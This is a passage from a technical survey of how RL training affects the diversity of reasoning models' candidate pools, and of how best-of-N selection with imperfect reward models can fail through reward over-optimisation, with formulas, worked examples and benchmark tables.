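| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the held-out problems, the first 150 training steps raised accuracy by 14.9 points and reduced coverage by 0.8 points. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3.2 points and reduced coverage by 4.4. On MATH500, coverage rose at first. In a comparison of six training algorithms, Reinforce++ ended with a pass@256 slightly above the base model's on all three sets of problems. How much the pool narrows therefore depends on the training method and how long training lasts, and a model can make most of its accuracy gain with almost no loss of coverage.

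Several checks make it unlikely that the loss of coverage is an artefact. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern as mathematics. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's recovered only a little coverage. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient β of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. A penalty that weak hardly constrains the model, since the exact solution would multiply the weight of a correct response by e^1000. But this doesn't explain why coverage fell further.

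### The dispute over new abilities

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model's abilities limit those of the trained model. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. The base model solved all of those and four more. Of 50 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those. The base model also gave the trained model's responses a high probability per token, although that test covered just two problems. By contrast, training on a stronger model's reasoning traces raised coverage at every k, which Yue and colleagues take as a sign that such training introduces new ways of reasoning.

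Critics point to problems that only the trained model solves. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a model trained to navigate mazes from images. On mazes with at least five steps or two turns, the untrained model's success rate was at or near zero in up to 512 attempts. The trained model reached about 10% on mazes with two turns and solved some mazes longer than any in its training data.

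*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right about different stages of training. In its account, early training concentrates on solutions that already work and may narrow the range, while prolonged training explores and can widen it. The GRPO run above instead lost most of its coverage late, though 450 steps may have been too few to reach the second stage.

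*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training. It finds that the model learns to solve some problems the base model never solved in 256 attempts, while a growing number of other problems become unsolved. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even as the model learns to solve new problems. Training only on problems where none of eight responses was correct raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks tested, whereas training on problems with higher success rates could lower it. Much of the narrowing may therefore come from continued training on problems the model can already solve.

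No number of failed attempts can prove that a response is impossible for the base model. If the base model solved a maze once in 1,000 attempts, it would still fail 512 times in a row about 60% of the time. The softmax never returns exactly zero, so a response can have zero probability only under a truncation rule such as top-p, which Yue and colleagues used for both models. In that case the zero comes from the decoding rule, not the model. They acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Pass@k can measure whether training makes a solution more or less likely to appear in a practical number of samples, and the maze result is a large change of that kind whether the base model's true success rate is zero or one in a thousand.

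### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that it is possible, at least partly, to get a trained model's accuracy without its narrower pool. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO side by side on the same text. They sampled each token from the base model at a temperature of 0.6, except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models had different most likely next tokens. At those positions, they used the trained model's most likely token.

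On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the borrowed tokens raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model scored 19.3%, so the tokens recovered about 90% of the gain from training. Power sampling, which sharpens the base model's distribution without using a reward, brought no consistent gain on the AIME problems tested.

The borrowed tokens matter partly because the rest of the response builds on them. Every response began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, and forcing that word on the base model raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. In a sample of successful responses, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary wording changes, and fewer than 3% involved opening words or reflection words such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule instead cut accuracy to 4.5%. Using the base model's own most likely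 token at the same positions gave 14.7%, so most of the benefit comes from using the trained model's most likely token there.

A separate run with more samples measured coverage.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Token replacement | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

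The trained model's lead over the base model disappeared at 256 attempts, as in the earlier study, but token replacement stayed ahead of both. It led the trained model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (95% interval just including zero). Pooling whole responses, 92% from the trained model and 8% from the base model, reached only 61.5%, so mixing the models within a response worked better than mixing whole responses. An 8-billion-parameter pair showed a similar pattern, with 72.5% for token replacement, 66.8% for the trained model and 68.3% for the base model.

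These comparisons hold the number of attempts equal, but not the amount of compute. Token replacement runs both models at every step, and its responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Some of the extra coverage could also come from lucky guesses, because the grading checked only final answers and more distinct answers mean more chances to guess correctly. Sixteen attempts contained an average of 8.8 distinct answers with token replacement and 8.0 with the trained model. The base model, however, gave even more distinct answers (9.4) and solved fewer problems.

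Zhang and colleagues note that their results don't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning, since the hybrid differs from both models and the finite number of samples in pass@k can't cover everything a model could write. The results do show that a trained model's preferences can be more useful in a candidate pool than its own samples suggest.

### Training for the best of N

Running two models at once is an expensive way to keep a pool varied, and one can instead train a single model for the way people will use it. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, replace the reward of a single response with the reward of the response that best-of-N returns. If a verifier recognises every correct response, this reward is simply the coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the success rate on one prompt.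 Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ is

$$N(1-p)^{N-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, p$$

Ordinary training follows the gradient of p alone. The extra factor also determines the best temperature for a large pool. For large N, it is nearly zero for prompts the model solves at least half the time, so training with it concentrates on the hard prompts.

For imperfect verifiers, Chow and colleagues approximate the output of best-of-N by reweighting the model's responses in a way similar to reward training. Each response's reward is the share of the model's other responses that it matches or beats, and the reweighting gets stronger as N grows.

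Their methods raised the pass@32 of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on a set of competition mathematics problems from 60.0% to 67.0%, and its pass@16 on HumanEval from 61.6% to 67.1%. Best-of-32 accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 26.8% to 30.8%. That accuracy stayed far below pass@32 because the verifier often failed to choose a correct response when the pool contained one.

### Rewarding a set of different answers

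Many rewards are sums of parts, such as the individual tests that a program should pass. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, use the parts to train for variety. Their method, VPO, has the model write three answers in one response, so that each can differ from those before it. Every answer y in this set S receives a vector of partial rewards r(x, y), and the whole set earns

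$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max_{y \in S}\; w \cdot r(x,y)\right]$$

where w is a random set of weights, one per part, that add up to 1. Each draw of w scores the set by its best answer under those weights.

Suppose a reward has two parts, and the possible answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). With fixed equal weights, the best policy always gives the third answer, for a reward of 0.6. Under VPO, three copies of that answer also earn 0.6, but a set with one answer of each kind earns 0.76.

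The main comparison is with GRPO on a fixed weighting of the same reward parts. One task, MuSiQue, has questions that each require combining facts from two to four paragraphs. Its reward had four parts for citing the right paragraphs and one for the answer. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues drew 30 candidates per question and counted two as distinct if their reward vectors differed. They called a candidate competent if it earned at least half the maximum score under the fixed weighting.

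| MuSiQue, Qwen3-1.7B | Base model | GRPO | VPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of three with more than one reward vector | 45.4% | 10.8% | 85.3% |
| Distinct candidates among 30 | 4.04 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Competent distinct candidates among 30 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.44 |
| Average best score among 30 | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.832 |

The base model's pool was the most varied, but its best candidate was worse than the other models' best, because about four in five of its distinct candidates were poor. GRPO made most candidates good but nearly identical. A pool offers a meaningful choice for a reward model to select from only if it contains several candidates that are both good and different. The number of distinct responses doesn't measure this, because varied mistakes also raise the count.

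The groups of three are not quite comparable, because a VPO group comes from one response to a prompt that asks for different answers, while the other groups are independent samples. The fall from 45.4% to 10.8% is a fair comparison, since both models sampled in the same way. Training directly for the best score in a group of four, without a reward vector, reached 0.802, more than two-thirds of the way from GRPO's score to VPO's.

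A higher temperature did not make up for GRPO's narrow pool. In separate runs on MuSiQue, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 improved GRPO's best-of-30 score from 0.767 to 0.788, while VPO never scored below 0.847. On EUREQA, where the model must identify a chain of five hidden entities, VPO also led at every temperature tested, but its lead shrank from 0.034 to 0.014, which is less than the standard deviation of VPO's score.

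A model whose responses are varied but mostly poor can still outscore trained models if the pool is large enough. In a maze task with gold and diamonds to collect, GRPO's average best score was 0.432 whether the pool held 3 candidates or 30. The untrained base model scored 0.341 with 3 candidates but 0.714 with 30, above VPO's 0.593. Its good routes were so rare that finding them took a large pool, and every training method tested had made some of them rarer.

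VPO can also give worse results for users who want only one answer. On MuSiQue, its single candidates averaged about 0.66, compared with 0.735 for GRPO. It had no advantage with a reward model whose five scores nearly always rose and fell together, because different answers could not then specialise in different scores. Each method had only one training run per task, so small differences between methods mean little.

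### Training on a model's own varied attempts

VPO needs a reward with several parts. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, widen the pool with no reward at all. Their method, DRY-SFT, asks a model for five solutions to each problem in turn, showing it all its earlier attempts and requesting a different one. It then trains the model to write each solution from the problem alone, without the earlier attempts:

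$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad y_i \text{ drawn after seeing } y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}$$

The model writes five solutions one after another, with its earlier attempts shown to it, and is then trained on them without anyone checking whether they are right. If it had written the solutions independently, this training would only teach it the distribution it already has. Showing it the earlier attempts makes its solutions more varied, and training carries that variety over to independent samples.

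Fithian and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three programming benchmarks, sampling 200 responses per problem at a temperature of 0.8. They trained the control in the same way on five independent solutions.

| Benchmark | pass@1, before | pass@1, DRY-SFT | pass@100, before | pass@100, DRY-SFT | pass@100, change for control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval+ | 75.7 | 73.5 | 85.1 | 96.0 | +0.7 |
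| MBPP+ | 66.5 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 87.4 | +1.8 |
| DS-1000 | 35.7 | 29.3 | 50.7 | 63.2 | −3.4 |

DRY-SFT outperformed the original model once each was allowed two or three samples per problem. Because the method trained on unchecked solutions to the test problems, Fithian and colleagues repeated the experiment, training on half of each benchmark and testing on the other half. Pass@100 still rose, from 88.8% to 95.6% on HumanEval+ and by 13 to 17 percentage points on the other two benchmarks.

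Across the three benchmarks, the original model failed all 200 attempts on each of 600 problems. The DRY-SFT version, trained only on the original model's own unfiltered writing, solved 244 of them, which illustrates how little 200 failures prove about what a model can do. The original model solved 37 problems that the DRY-SFT version never solved.

Raising the temperature comes closer to matching DRY-SFT than it did to matching VPO. On HumanEval+, Fithian and colleagues tried 12 temperatures with the original model, and the best, 2.6, gave a pass@100 of 91.0%. DRY-SFT scored 5.0 points higher, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the higher temperature alone gave more than half of the improvement over the original setting. The methods differ more clearly in how varied their correct programs are. On a scale from 0 to 1 that compares syntax trees, correct programs for the same problem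 differed by an average of 0.264 after DRY-SFT, 0.175 at the best temperature and 0.072 in the original setting.

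## How a reward model ranks the pool and where it goes wrong

Training methods such as VPO and DRY-SFT can fill a pool with good and varied candidates, but best-of-N shows the user only the candidate that the reward model scores highest, even if that score is wrong.

### The distribution that best-of-N produces

Best-of-N changes the probability of each response, and the new probabilities depend only on the order in which the reward model ranks the responses. Assume that no two responses have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y if all N samples score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself. This gives the formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*:

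$$p_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Suppose the reward model ranks "Yes always" first, "No never" second and "No sorry" third. The best of four samples is then "Yes always" with probability 1 − 0.6^4, or 0.870. It is "No never" with probability 0.6^4 − 0.27^4, or 0.124, and "No sorry" with probability 0.27^4, or 0.005.

Suppose that "Yes always" is correct but the reward model ranks "No sorry" above it, with "No never" last. With four samples, the probability of selecting "No sorry" rises from 0.27 to 1 − 0.73^4, or 0.716.

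| Pool size N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pool contains "Yes always" | 0.400 | 0.640 | 0.870 | 0.9997 |
| Best-of-N returns "Yes always" | 0.400 | 0.424 | 0.272 | 0.007 |
| Best-of-N returns "No sorry" | 0.270 | 0.467 | 0.716 | 0.993 |

Best-of-N with two samples is slightly more accurate than a single sample, because the reward model scores the correct response higher than "No never". With four samples, it is already less accurate than a single sample, although the pool contains the correct response 87% of the time.

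### How far best-of-N moves from the original

The usual measure of how far best-of-N departs from the model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the new probability to the old one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_N \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p_N(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{p_N(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

With four samples and the correct order, the three responses contribute 0.677, −0.121 and −0.021, for a total of 0.53 nats.

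An upper bound depends on N alone. Arrange all responses on a line from 0 to 1, from the lowest score to the highest, and give each a segment as long as its probability. A sample is then a random point on the line, and best-of-N takes the highest of N points, which has density $N u^{N-1}$ at position u. The divergence of this density from the uniform one is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

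The user sees only which segment the point falls in, and merging points into segments cannot increase the divergence. For N = 4, the bound is 0.64. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) applies similar reasoning to other measures of divergence.

Several earlier papers treated the bound as exact. Beirami and colleagues disprove this with an example of two equally likely responses, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as N increases. But if no response has a probability above δ, the bound's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For δ of one in a billion and N = 1,000, that is 0.002 nats, so the bound is almost exact for long responses.

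A small divergence doesn't mean the selection was good. With the wrong order in the table, the divergence at N = 4 is 0.55 nats, nearly the same as with the right order.

### Missing candidates and misranked candidates

Best-of-N can fail because the pool contains no good candidate or because the reward model ranks a good candidate too low. An oracle, which always picks a correct candidate if there is one, separates the two causes. If the oracle succeeds on a share C of the prompts and the reward model on a share A, then

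$$1 - A = (1 - C) + (C - A)$$

1 − C is the share of prompts with no correct candidate, and C − A is the share where a correct candidate exists but the reward model ranks a wrong one first. In the example with the wrong order and N = 4, these shares are 0.13 and 0.60. In Chow and colleagues' experiment, before their training, 40.0% of the competition mathematics problems had no correct candidate among 32, and the verifier failed to select an available correct candidate on another 33.2%.

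*RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions governed by rules, shows how to measure the effect of N with a single pool of 16 ranked candidates. In a random subset of N candidates, the one that ranks r-th overall comes out on top with probability

$$\binom{16-r}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{16}{N}$$

Adding up this probability over the correct candidates gives the accuracy of best-of-N, with no need to generate new pools. For example, suppose only one of the 16 candidates is correct and the reward model ranks it third.

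| Subset size N | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle is correct | 6.3% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Reward model is correct | 6.3% | 15.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Lost to ranking | 0% | 9.3% | 36.7% | 100% |

As N grows, the oracle's accuracy can never fall, but the reward model's can. Drawing more samples is worthwhile when most of the loss comes from pools that lack a correct response. When most of it comes from the reward model's ranking errors, more samples may lower accuracy.

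### Why larger pools expose errors

Random noise in the scores already makes the highest score misleading. Suppose a response's score is its true quality X plus independent noise Z, where both are normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of a response with score s is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{score} = s] = s\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and the reward model's error vary equally, a response with a score of 3 has an expected quality of only 1.5. A larger pool still helps because expected quality keeps rising with the score. Accuracy falls as the pool grows only if errors are more concentrated among the highest-scoring responses.

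Best-of-N can return a bad response even if the language model rarely produces it. Suppose a reward model is accurate except for one kind of bad response, which has a probability of 0.001 and receives the top score because of its formatting. Best-of-N returns such a response whenever the pool contains one, which happens 0.4% of the time with a pool of 4, 9.5% with a pool of 100, and 63% with a pool of 1,000.

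Raising the temperature can have the same effect as enlarging the pool. If it raises the probability of the bad response from 0.001 to 0.01, a pool of 100 contains it at least once 63% of the time. Methods that widen the pool can therefore make both good responses and reward-model errors more likely. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, attribute the errors to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, since a reward model may have learned to favour surface patterns that have little to do with correctness.

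### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers call this decline reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive for their purpose, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then selected responses by the proxy's score and checked the gold score of each selected response.

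The gold score first rose with N and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this form from data with N up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with N up to 60,000, about 10 nats. They computed the divergence with the formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be only a bound, but for long responses the difference is probably small.

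Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The setup would miss a fault shared by the gold model and its proxies, because the fault would not lower the gold score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) combines the amount of training data and the strength of selection in a single formula. It uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built on models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and finds that performance grows roughly as

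$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the KL budget. Once K passes a multiple of log M, further selection brings no gain. K grows like log N for best-of-N, so the largest useful pool should grow as some power of M. Doubling the pool again and again without collecting more preference data eventually stops paying.

### How regret can grow with N

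Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give guarantees that hold for any model and reward model that meet their conditions. They assume that each response has a true reward between 0 and a maximum R, and that the reward model's mean squared error is ε², averaged over the language model's own responses. They measure regret, the gap in expected true reward between a good target distribution $\pi_T$ and the method's output. How well the model covers the target enters through

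$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}\left[\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here a smaller C is better. In the earlier "Volvo" example, C is about 83. For N somewhat larger than C, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R\, C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response as good as the target's. The second term rises with N. Best-of-N can return a response only if the pool contains it, so it returns any given response with at most N times its original probability. The mean squared error on the responses it returns can therefore be as large as Nε².

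Huang and colleagues also construct tasks on which regret grows this way. The formatting example is similar. If a reward model overrates one response in a thousand by a full point, ε² is 0.001, but best-of-1,000 returns a bad response 63% of the time. With the best choice of N, best-of-N's guaranteed regret shrinks like ε^(2/3) as the reward model improves, while the best possible method's shrinks like ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

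Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much any response's probability can grow. It aims at the distribution

$$p(y \mid x)\, \max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, β sets how cautious the method is, and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The software draws N responses and finds the λ for which the average weight, the factor after p, is 1. It then goes through a set of samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one it accepts. (If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary sample.) No response's probability can grow by more than a factor of about R/β, however many samples the software draws.

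In the same wrong order as before, "No sorry" scores 1, "Yes always" scores 0.8 and "No never" scores 0. With β = 0.5, λ is 0.134, and the probabilities are 0.53 for "Yes always" and 0.47 for "No sorry". A larger N only brings the method closer to these values, whereas best-of-16 returns "No sorry" 99% of the time.

The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K compared with ordinary sampling, for four reward models.

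| Reward model | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |

Pessimism prevents the loss with the weakest reward model and makes almost no difference with the two strongest. Huang and colleagues note that many of the differences across their tasks are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours their method, because it uses the best β for that method but a single, very large N for best-of-N. A user with a good reward model may only need to choose N well.

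### How well current rankers choose

*Poolwise* (2026) points out that any amount that depends only on the prompt can be added to a reward model's scores without changing its best-of-N choices. A model that only gives higher scores to answers to easy prompts can therefore agree well with human ratings across a dataset, yet be unable to rank the answers to any one prompt.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four candidate responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Landesberg reports the recovery rate:

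$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{oracle's choice} - \text{random choice}}$$

Each term is the average quality of the chosen responses. GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain and picked the best candidate for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Ties explain part of this result. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both candidates the same score in two-thirds of the pairs of similar candidates. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on the same 7,000 pairs. These pairs include 500 easy ones that raise both figures, and the gain was less reliable in stricter tests with four candidates. The judge was a general chat model from August 2025, not a trained reward model, so newer or specialised rankers may do better. But Landesberg found the same pattern with five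 other judges.

Specialised reward models do well on mathematics. A process reward model scores each step of a solution as well as the whole. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests several on MATH500, with six generators and pools of 8 to 128 responses. A single response was correct 64.4% of the time on average. Best-of-N reached 72.1% with one earlier reward model and 74.4% with the paper's own method, a gain of ten points over a single response, about two of which came from the choice of reward model. Many of the remaining errors may come from ranking, since Ji and colleagues found a correct answer among 16 samples for 90% of these problems with Qwen2.5-7B, though the two studies used different generators.

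### Soft best-of-N

One way to limit the damage from a mistaken top score is to let other candidates win sometimes. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws one candidate from the pool at random, with probability

$$\Pr(\text{choose } y_i) = \frac{e^{r(y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r(y_j)/\lambda}}$$

A small λ gives ordinary best-of-N, and a large λ makes every candidate equally likely to be chosen. As N grows with λ fixed, the output approaches the distribution proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, which is also the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty. With ordinary best-of-N, the output instead keeps moving towards the highest possible score as N grows.

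The divergence between the limit and the actual output shrinks like 1/N. For scores between 0 and 1, it is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/N. With λ = 0.2, a pool of 100 samples is enough to keep the divergence below 0.37, but with λ = 0.1 the same bound requires about 15,000. In the wrong-order example, λ = 0.5 and a large pool give "Yes always" and "No sorry" a probability of 0.46 each. The method helps here because the two scores are close. If the reward model had scored "Yes always" at 0, soft selection would have made it less likely than in ordinary sampling.

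These results concern the reward model's own scores, so they don't show that the chosen responses are better. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots, using 75 candidates and four temperatures. The benefit was modest, and no temperature was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding constraint violations under every type of reward error.

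### Preferring typical responses

If reward models make their worst errors on unusual responses, a penalty for being unusual should help. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add each candidate's average similarity to the rest of the pool to its reward:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y}\; \left[ R(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{y'} u(y, y') \right]$$

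With β = 0 this is best-of-N, and with a very large β it is minimum Bayes risk decoding. The similarity u compares the sentence embeddings of two texts, which are vectors that represent meaning. Jinnai and colleagues first tried a penalty based on the model's own probabilities, but it seldom improved on best-of-N. The model assigns probabilities to "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as if they were unrelated responses, while their sentence embeddings are close together.

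Jinnai and colleagues tested pools of up to 128 responses from two models, with prompts about helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions. Three weak reward models ranked the candidates, and a stronger one judged the results, with no human judges. The weak models' rankings correlated with the stronger model's at only 0.32 to 0.40. They report that the combined score outperforms both best-of-N and minimum Bayes risk decoding in a wide range of settings. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20, so it needs to be tuned for each reward model.

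The penalty helps only if the response that the reward model overrates is unusual. In the three-response example, "No sorry" gives the same answer as "No never" and is more typical than "Yes always", so the similarity term would reinforce the reward model's mistake.

Yu and colleagues measure instead how unusual a response looks to the reward model. They train a small network to predict one of the reward model's hidden states, using typical responses. It predicts poorly on responses unlike those it has seen, so they subtract the squared prediction error from the reward, with a weight λ:

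$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

Here T is the true hidden state and P is the predicted one. They argue that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative because it holds back good unusual responses as well as bad ones. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with responses ranked by OASST, at the best pool size and at N = 512. The network was trained only on GSM8K.

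| Ranking by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH500, best N | MATH500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the decline. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response works best, so this reward model probably ranked responses poorly there. The GSM8K result is the most convincing of the three, because accuracies on the other two benchmarks are surprisingly low for an instruction-tuned model.

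### Sampling from a fixed target with QAlign

Soft best-of-N chooses among independent samples, so it struggles when high-scoring responses are rare. QAlign, which Faria and Smith (2025) introduce in *Sample, Don't Search*, aims for the same distribution, proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, by revising one response many times. Like Karan and Du's power sampler, it rewrites the current response y from a random position, but it accepts the new version y′ with probability

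$$\min\left(1,\; e^{(r(x,y') - r(x,y))/\beta}\; \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right)$$

where |y| is the length of y. The model's own probabilities cancel out, because the model also writes the revisions. QAlign therefore doesn't need access to those probabilities, only an interface that can continue a partial response. With β = 0.5, it accepts a revision of equal length whose score is 0.2 lower 67% of the time, so a single overrated response doesn't automatically win.

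QAlign picks its answer from the accepted responses by majority voting or, for open-ended tasks, by minimum Bayes risk decoding. More computation brings its samples closer to a fixed target, whereas Faria and Smith show that a larger N in best-of-N acts roughly like a lower β if the scores follow a bell curve.

With a reward model trained for mathematics, QAlign raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K by 35% relative to a single response. With a general reward model, it raised the average accuracy of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, by 57% across five benchmarks. Voting over many responses would account for part of these gains, so majority voting, reward-weighted voting and best-of-N are fairer comparisons. Faria and Smith report that QAlign outperformed all three, and its accuracy didn't fall with more computation. As in power sampling, though, the steps must run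 one after another.

### Rankers that read the generator's hidden states

Most reward models process every candidate from scratch. *Language Ranker* (2025) instead ranks candidates using hidden states from the model that wrote them. Because that model has already computed these states, this kind of ranker can be much smaller than a separate reward model, but it needs access to the model's internals.

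A ranker trained on one generator's hidden states can still miss good candidates. Gekhman and colleagues' probe, for example, chose a correct answer only a little over half as often as an oracle. Such a ranker would also need retraining to rank another model's responses.

### Scoring unfinished responses

Best-of-N finishes every response before scoring any of them. Other methods score partial responses, which can save computation and also changes which candidates enter the pool. Reward-augmented decoding does this at every token. The software takes the model's most probable next tokens, asks a reward model to score the text with each one added, and raises the probability of tokens with high scores:

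$$q(v) \propto p(v \mid \text{text so far})\; e^{\beta\, r(\text{text so far},\, v)}$$

Speculative rejection starts many responses in parallel. At intervals, it scores the unfinished texts, stops those with the lowest scores and continues the rest. Beirami and colleagues describe it as a faster version of best-of-N.

Choosing part by part can be much more efficient than choosing among complete responses when the quality of each part doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a response has ten independent parts, each good with probability 0.5. The best of four complete responses has 6.6 good parts on average. Writing four versions of each part and keeping the best gives 9.4, for the same amount of text. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses this kind of reward and finds that best-of-N becomes inefficient as the blocks get longer. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing block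 by block can reach similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with about a tenth of the samples.

Real text rarely divides so neatly, and a low-scoring beginning can lead to the best response. Suppose "No sorry" has a true reward of 1, "Yes always" 0.6 and "No never" 0. After one token, even a perfect reward model can only predict the average reward, which is 0.45 for "No" and 0.6 for "Yes". With four samples, best-of-N returns "No sorry" 71.6% of the time. If the software instead drops the two lowest-scoring beginnings after the first token, it returns that response only 24.6% of the time.

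Reward models trained only on complete responses may be unreliable on partial ones. Process reward models are better suited to scoring partial responses, but searching more widely with them doesn't always improve accuracy. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used one such model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, to guide a beam search that kept four partial solutions. Accuracy on MATH500 was 74.8% when the search tried 4 continuations, 74.0% with 8 and 75.8% with 12.

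Early scoring also makes failures harder to diagnose. If the reward model discards a partial response that would have been correct, checking only the final pool with an oracle can make this ranking error look like a failure to generate a good candidate. On a test set, developers can check for this by finishing the discarded responses and counting how many are correct.
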